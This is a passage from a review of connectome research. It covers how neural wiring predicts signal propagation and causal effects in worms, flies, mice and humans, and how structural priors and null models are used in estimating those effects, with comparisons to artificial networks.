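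Sar, Patton and colleagues (2026), in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, stimulated neurons in a model of the connectome, grouped those that responded alike, and compared the groups with circuits known to control behavior. The circuits for forward and backward movement fell largely into distinct groups, while those for sensing chemicals and touch each spanned several. The responses were simulated rather than measured, and the model treats 26 neurons as inhibitory and the others as excitatory, a common convention with little direct evidence. It also leaves out the pharynx, the one group whose wiring clearly matched its measured signals.

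### Flies, marmosets and humans

Predictions about small circuits have sometimes worked well. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, describe two types of neuron in the fruit fly's visual system. The first type takes input from one group of object-detecting cells and inhibits another group, and the second type does the reverse, so researchers predicted that the circuit acts as a switch between the two groups. They also predicted from the wiring that aggression would affect the switch, and experiments confirmed that aggressive behavior depends on it. This prediction required knowing that the connections are inhibitory, and it concerned only a few direct connections. A review is also more likely to include successes like this than failed predictions.

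In larger brains, researchers usually compare whole regions. *A hierarchy of time constants and reliable signal propagation in the marmoset cerebral cortex* (2025) simulated the stimulation of one area of a marmoset's cortex. The simulated peak responses in other areas had a correlation of 0.82 with those in an earlier experiment, even though nobody had adjusted the model to fit it. This is a strong result for one stimulated area, but distance alone might predict some of the pattern because nearby areas tend to have stronger connections.

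Momi, Ozdemir and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation of resting-state network nodes preferentially propagates to structurally rather than functionally connected regions*, compared two kinds of map in 24 people. They applied magnetic pulses through the skull to two sites, which belong to different brain networks, and recorded the response with electrodes on the scalp. For each site, they had two maps of where the signal might go:

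- A structural map showed regions that nerve fibers from the site appeared to reach on a diffusion MRI scan.
- A functional map showed regions whose activity rose and fell with the site's while the person rested.

Over the 350 milliseconds after a pulse, activity was stronger in the regions on the structural map, both for the two sites and when they were tested again a month later. The number of regions the fibers reached accounted for 58% to 82% of the variation in the response, depending on the site and the visit. The fibers also reached well beyond each site's own network. For one site, only about 35% of the area they reached was in that network.

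These results suggest that structure predicts where a signal goes better than correlation does, but the data are much coarser than the worm's. Diffusion scans cannot show individual synapses or which way a fiber carries signals, and scalp recordings locate activity only approximately.

Functional connections play a larger role in more direct measurements of how signals spread. In *Combined population and patient-specific brain networks predict electrical stimulation propagation*, Lavelle, Ojemann and colleagues (2026) used electrodes inside the brains of 34 people with epilepsy to test how well they could predict which sites would respond to a pulse. The median ROC area was 0.84. At short range, the best predictors were distance and data from other people. At long range, predictions depended strongly on which sites had been active together in the same patient, especially just before the pulse.

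The structural data came from a typical brain rather than from scans of the patients, so this doesn't show that wiring matters less over long distances. The 0.84 also reflects more than wiring, because the predictors included a published atlas of how other people's brains had responded to stimulation.

### Which of these mismatches can occur in an artificial network?

Some of the reasons the worm's wiring poorly predicts how signals spread don't apply to artificial networks. Nothing in a transformer acts like a neuropeptide, because every signal travels along an edge of the full computational graph. The weight file also gives the exact strength and sign of every connection, which biologists often have to guess. For example, the worm neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit the neuron AIY but excites it, because AFD also releases neuropeptides.

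Biologists also have to compare a connectome from a few worms with responses from other worms, whose wiring may differ. With an artificial network, the wiring and the responses come from the same system. A simulation that uses all of the network's weights and code is the network, so it gives the exact response to any intervention.

Thresholds are the first of three other reasons that wiring alone can mislead in either kind of network. In *The Drosophila connectome reveals axo-axonic synapses on descending neurons* (2026), researchers stimulated the giant fibers, neurons that trigger a fly's escape jump, just below the level that reliably produces a response. The jump and flight muscles responded about 20% of the time. When the researchers also activated neurons that connect to the giant fibers' axons, the muscles responded to the same stimulus nearly every time. An MLP neuron can likewise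 stay inactive when it receives one signal until another raises its total input above zero.

The effect of a connection can also depend on the network's state. In the worm, responses between the same pair of neurons varied in size, timing and sometimes sign. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* (2025) notes that worms can learn within a minute, so a map averaged over many trials can miss changes that affect behavior. A transformer's attention scores vary too, but rerunning a prompt restores the model's exact state, whereas a worm may have changed since the last trial.

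Finally, a signal can travel between two neurons by several routes. The worm atlas measures total effects, so a directly connected pair might show no response because an indirect route cancels the direct one, as in the three-node network where C = 2A − 2B. Measuring the direct effect separately would show whether this had happened, but that is much harder in a worm than in a language model.

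## How is known wiring used as a prior when causal effects are estimated?

A connectome shows which neurons connect, but researchers still have to estimate how strongly one neuron affects another. Knowing the wiring can reduce the data they need. They can treat the wiring as a hard constraint, which fixes every absent connection at zero, or as a soft prior, which pulls each estimate toward a value based on the wiring but lets the data override that value.

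### Hard constraints and soft priors

Let M be the network's connection mask, with a 1 for each connection and 0 elsewhere. Under a hard constraint, the weights are

W = M ⊙ W̃,

where W̃ holds the adjustable strengths and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The zeros stay at zero whatever the data show. CircuitLasso's regressions on transformers use a constraint of this kind, because they allow no weight from a later component to an earlier one.

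A soft prior starts with a guess μ for each weight, such as the number of synapses times a constant. It assumes that the true weight follows a bell curve around μ with variance γ². If the measurements have noise of variance σ², the most probable weights into one neuron are

w = (XᵀX + kI)⁻¹(XᵀY + kμ), where k = σ²/γ².

X holds the recorded activity of the input neurons, Y holds that of the receiving neuron, and I is the identity matrix. With n measurements of a single input whose average square is 1, this becomes a weighted average:

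w = (n × estimate from data + k × μ) / (n + k).

The prior therefore counts as k extra measurements. Suppose neuron A has synapses onto Y and neuron B has none. The wiring suggests weights of 0.5 and 0, while the data alone give 0.8 and 0.2. We are fairly unsure about A's strength, so we set k = 2 for A. We are more confident that B has no effect, so we set k = 100 for B. If A and B are uncorrelated, the estimates are:

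| Neuron | Wiring | Data alone | Hard constraint | Soft prior, n = 100 | Soft prior, n = 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| B | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The hard constraint is correct from the start if B's apparent effect is only noise. But if B does affect Y, perhaps through a chemical that the connectome doesn't show, the regression will detect the effect as data accumulate only if it uses the soft prior. The hard constraint can also distort other weights. If A and B vary by the same amount and have a correlation of 0.5, leaving out B raises A's estimate from 0.8 to 0.9, because the regression assigns part of B's effect to A.

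### The fly effectome

Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024), in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, propose a soft prior for estimating the fruit fly's "effectome", the full set of direct effects between neurons in its brain. The brain has about 10 billion ordered pairs of neurons, far too many to measure without prior knowledge, but only about 0.01% of pairs have a synapse.

Their model is linear:

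r(t) = W r(t−1) + V L(t) + ε(t).

Here r(t) is the activity of every neuron at time t, W is the effectome, L(t) is the power of the lasers that stimulate some of the neurons, V is the lasers' effect on those neurons, and ε(t) is everything else. W contains only direct effects. Multiplying W by itself gives the effects that travel through two synapses.

The lasers vary at random, which solves the problem of unrecorded causes. When an unrecorded neuron D feeds both B and C, a regression can wrongly give B an effect on C, but a randomly varying laser aimed at B is unrelated to D. If the laser changes B and C doesn't respond, B has no effect on C. Statisticians call such a laser an instrumental variable, meaning a source of variation that is independent of the hidden causes and can affect the outcome only through the variable under study. For one stimulated neuron X and one target Y, the estimate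 is

effect of X on Y = Cov(Y(t+1), L(t)) / Cov(X(t), L(t)),

where Cov, the covariance, measures how two quantities vary together. If an extra unit of laser power raises X by 2 and then raises Y by 0.6, the effect is 0.3. Separating the effects of several neurons requires at least as many independent lasers as stimulated neurons.

To add the connectome, Pospisil and colleagues calculate the part of X's activity that the laser explains, then regress Y on that part using the soft-prior formula. In their simulations, each weight's prior variance equals the size of its wiring-based value plus a small constant. This pulls weights between unconnected neurons strongly toward zero and constrains the others only weakly.

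Pospisil and colleagues tested the prior on a simulated brain of 121,327 neurons, stimulating one neuron and recording all of them. Without the prior, the estimates were right on average but very noisy. Most of the total error came from neurons with no connection to the stimulated one, because small errors on so many zero weights add up. The prior reduced the total squared error at least tenfold. With the largest amount of simulated data, estimates with the prior explained most of the variation in the true weights, while those without it were still worse than guessing the average weight. The researchers describe the reduction in data needed as at least tenfold in one place and as several orders of magnitude in another.

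The test conditions favored the prior. Pospisil and colleagues drew the true weights from almost the same distribution that the prior assumes, chose the best settings for the prior in advance, and made the laser signal ten times as strong as the noise. They acknowledge that the estimates would converge slowly under many other conditions. Still, most of the benefit comes from knowing which weights are zero, so it doesn't depend on accurate guesses about the strengths. Even with a completely wrong prior, the estimates converge to the right values given enough data, but more slowly.

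Real neurons are nonlinear, so the laser method would measure the effect of a small perturbation while the brain is in a particular state. Pospisil and colleagues therefore recommend the weakest effective stimulation, since a strong pulse would average over several states.

The connectome can also help researchers decide which neurons to stimulate first. Pospisil and colleagues looked for the eigenvectors of the wiring matrix, which are patterns of activity that the linear model multiplies by a fixed factor, called the eigenvalue, at each step. Some patterns also rotate between two forms. A pattern with a factor of 0.9 keeps 35% of its strength after ten steps, while one with a factor of 0.5 keeps 0.1%. Patterns with large factors should therefore have the largest total effect on the brain. The top ten patterns involved an average of only about 50 neurons each. The neurons in the first pattern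 matched a circuit that biologists had already proposed for comparing the motion seen by the two eyes.

All of these results come from simulations and analysis of the wiring. In 2024, researchers could select, stimulate, record and identify individual fly neurons with separate technologies, but nobody had combined these technologies in a single experiment.

### Training a fly's wiring to see motion

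*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) uses the wiring as a hard constraint and fits its model without recordings. The artificial network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and 1,513,231 connections, all taken from maps of the fly's visual system. The connectome doesn't give the neurons' response speeds, their resting voltages or the strength of a single synapse, so the network learned these in training.

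Neurons of the same type shared the same values, which left only 734 unknown numbers. For connections from one type of neuron to another, strength was proportional to the number of synapses, so ten synapses were twice as strong as five. Training could set a different strength per synapse for each pair of types.

The researchers trained the network to estimate motion in videos. A second network converted its activity into an estimate, but it received that activity from only one moment at a time, so it couldn't detect motion by itself. They trained 50 versions and compared the simulated neurons with real ones from 26 earlier studies. Some fly neurons respond more to light turning on and others to light turning off. The median prediction was right for all 32 cell types whose preference is known, and the version that performed best on the task was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted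 that T4 neurons detect moving bright edges and T5 neurons detect moving dark ones.

To find out which information mattered, Lappalainen and colleagues withheld parts of it:

| What the model had | Light on or off | Sensitive to direction? | Which direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wiring data, no training | good | poor | poor |
| Training, connections between cell types only | poor | poor | poor |
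| Training, connections between individual neurons and their signs | good | good | poor |
| Training, all wiring data including synapse counts | good | good | good |

The first row shows that wiring alone can predict some properties, but predicting a neuron's preferred direction of motion required both training and synapse counts. The wiring data also include whether each connection is excitatory or inhibitory, which the researchers inferred from gene expression. The models did poorly when all excitatory cell types shared one set of values and all inhibitory types shared another.

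Even with all of this information, the 50 versions differed in how they modeled T4c, a type of T4 neuron that detects upward motion in real flies. In some versions T4c preferred upward motion, in others downward motion, and in the rest it had no preference. The average task errors of these groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively. The correct group did best, but its error was less than 0.4% lower than the downward group's, so task performance barely separates the two mechanisms.

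The upward and downward versions also differed in Mi4 and Mi9, two types of neuron that feed T4c, whose preferences for light and dark were swapped between the versions. When the researchers kept only the versions with the correct direction for T4c, Mi4 and Mi9 also had the correct preferences, so a single measurement settled the behavior of all three types.

Sparse wiring should make such disagreements rarer, since it leaves fewer strengths to adjust. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this on networks that recognize handwritten digits. They copied a network's connections but not their strengths, then trained the copy on the same task. The median correlation between the activity of matching neurons was 0.85 when 10% of possible connections existed and 0.38 when 80% did. When the copy also received noisy estimates of the strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every connection density,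 so knowing the approximate strengths can make up for dense wiring.

### How a few recordings can settle the rest

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) developed a general theory of this problem in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*. A "teacher" network represents the real brain. A "student" network is built with the same connections and weights, but without information about the properties of individual neurons, such as how strongly each one responds to its input. The researchers train the student to match recordings from some of the teacher's neurons, then check its predictions for the others.

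A chain of three neurons shows why the student can fail. Suppose A feeds B and B feeds C, both with a known weight of 1, but B and C each multiply their input by an unknown gain. If we know only that C's activity is six times A's, the gains could be 2 and 3, or any other pair whose product is 6. A single recording of B determines both gains. If B's activity is twice A's, B's gain is 2, so C's must be 3.

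*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* concludes that a connectome is often not enough to determine the activity of a network that performs a given task, but that recording a small subset of neurons can remove the ambiguity. The number of neurons that must be recorded depends on the dimensionality of the activity, not the size of the network. Dimensionality is the number of independent patterns that combine to produce the activity. For example, if 1,000 neurons all follow different mixtures of the same three patterns, the dimensionality is three. The theory also ranks neurons by how much recording each one would improve the predictions.

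Beiran and Litwin-Kumar tested the theory on networks built from two fly connectomes, one for a larva's movement circuits and one for an adult's sense of direction. With recordings from a few neurons, the student predicted the activity of the others well above chance. These predictions failed without the connectome. But the student's weights matched the teacher's exactly, whereas a real connectome contains errors and gives synapse counts instead of true strengths.

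### Does a structural prior help in new situations?

A model that predicts familiar data well may still be wrong about the causes. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, tested this on a simulated zebrafish whose true circuit they knew. The circuit had 36 units that helped the fish respond to moving patterns. A language model wrote and repeatedly improved programs that predicted the units' activity. The researchers gave these programs data from three kinds of visual motion and kept a fourth for testing.

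The best program from an unrestricted search had an error almost ten times lower than standard forecasting methods on familiar kinds of motion, but it did much worse on a fourth, unfamiliar kind. It had missed the connections that bring visual signals into one group of units and had instead made those units influence one another, which they don't do in the real circuit.

Lueckmann and colleagues then ran the search again, telling the language model which connections exist but not their strengths or signs. The best resulting program did far better than the unrestricted program on the new kind of motion. The error in its estimated effects between units was less than one-thirtieth as large, and it recovered which connections excite and which inhibit.

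Some of this improvement came directly from the instructions, which ruled out the false connections that the first program had relied on. The instructions also described the circuit's hierarchy and the role of its inputs, so the experiment doesn't show how much the list of connections contributed alone. The signs and relative strengths of the connections are better evidence, since the search had to infer them from the activity. The data were also much cleaner than real recordings, with every unit visible and the sensory input known. When the researchers removed the sensory input, even the true circuit predicted activity worse than a simple average, so a correct model can look wrong if an important input is missing.

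In mice, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, used general rules about wiring instead of a map of individual connections. They fitted networks to recordings of normal activity and then tested whether the networks could predict the effects of optogenetic stimulation, which uses light to control selected neurons. Their constrained networks followed these rules:

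- Each neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them.
- Inhibitory neurons connect only within their own brain area.
- Connections between areas are sparse. This was a soft prior, which training could override.
- Neurons communicate in discrete spikes.

The researchers first tried this on two simulated circuits, each with two areas, A and B. One circuit had connections from B back to A and the other didn't, yet their normal activity was almost identical. In each trial, the areas were either both active or both quiet. The researchers switched B on or off and compared the change in how often A became active with each fitted network's prediction. The average error was 7 percentage points for the constrained networks and 48.5 points for ordinary ones.

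The advantage was smaller in real mice. The mice had learned to lick for water after a touch on a whisker, and the researchers fitted networks to 1,500 neurons from six brain areas. When experimenters switched off one area at a time, the constrained networks predicted the change in licking with an average error of 16 percentage points, compared with 21 for ordinary networks. The constrained networks underestimated the effects of switching off three of the six areas.

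In both the simulated circuits and the mice, the ordinary networks fitted normal activity better but predicted interventions worse, so a researcher who chose a model by its fit to normal activity would have picked the wrong one for predicting interventions. Most of the improvement in those predictions came from the rules about signs and local inhibition. This makes sense because the light acted on particular types of neuron, and an ordinary network could give an inhibitory neuron an excitatory effect. The sparsity prior did not clearly help.

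### Is it the wiring that helps?

A model built from a connectome may succeed for reasons that have little to do with its particular connections. To check, researchers compare it with a null model, which keeps some features of the real network and randomizes others. How the comparison can be interpreted depends on which features are kept. If the null model has a different number of connections per neuron, for example, a difference in performance might come from that alone.

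Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, compared real and random wiring in the fly vision network that Lappalainen and colleagues built. The task was to tell which way an edge was moving. After five training steps, the network with the real wiring had a loss of 0.514 and the randomly wired network had a loss of 0.698. But both had started from values learned by a network with the real wiring, which favored the connectome. When both started from the same random values, the advantage disappeared, with the difference in loss falling from 0.184 to −0.002.

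The randomly wired network was still slightly more active than the real one. Dhiman then used a stricter null model, which repeatedly swaps the targets of two connections (a to b and c to d become a to d and c to b), so each neuron keeps the same number of incoming and outgoing connections. Compared with this null model, the real wiring no longer had lower activity, and the losses were again nearly equal.

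This is good evidence that the original advantage in loss came from the starting values, but we can learn little from it about whether real wiring helps in the long run. Dhiman trained the networks for only 5 or 10 steps on 12 stimuli, so they may have learned almost nothing. The target direction has two coordinates, and always guessing zero for both would give an average squared error of 0.5 per coordinate. If Dhiman's loss is this average, even the connectome's loss of 0.514 is no better than what a network would get by ignoring the stimulus and guessing zero.

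The stricter null model is also only partly random. Dhiman made 250,000 swaps in a network with about 1.5 million connections, and each swap changes two connections, so at least two-thirds of the real ones stayed in place. The result for activity depends on this, but the result for loss doesn't, because the advantage had already disappeared against the fully random network.

Dhiman's experiment measured how quickly a network learns, so it doesn't contradict the evidence that wiring helps predict the activity of real neurons. In the worm, for example, models with shuffled connections predicted measured responses much less accurately than models with the real ones. Whether the exact wiring matters can also depend on which part of the response researchers examine. For the fly larva, *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) reports that the number and strength of each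 neuron's connections govern the overall response, while the exact wiring governs how inputs are routed through the brain.
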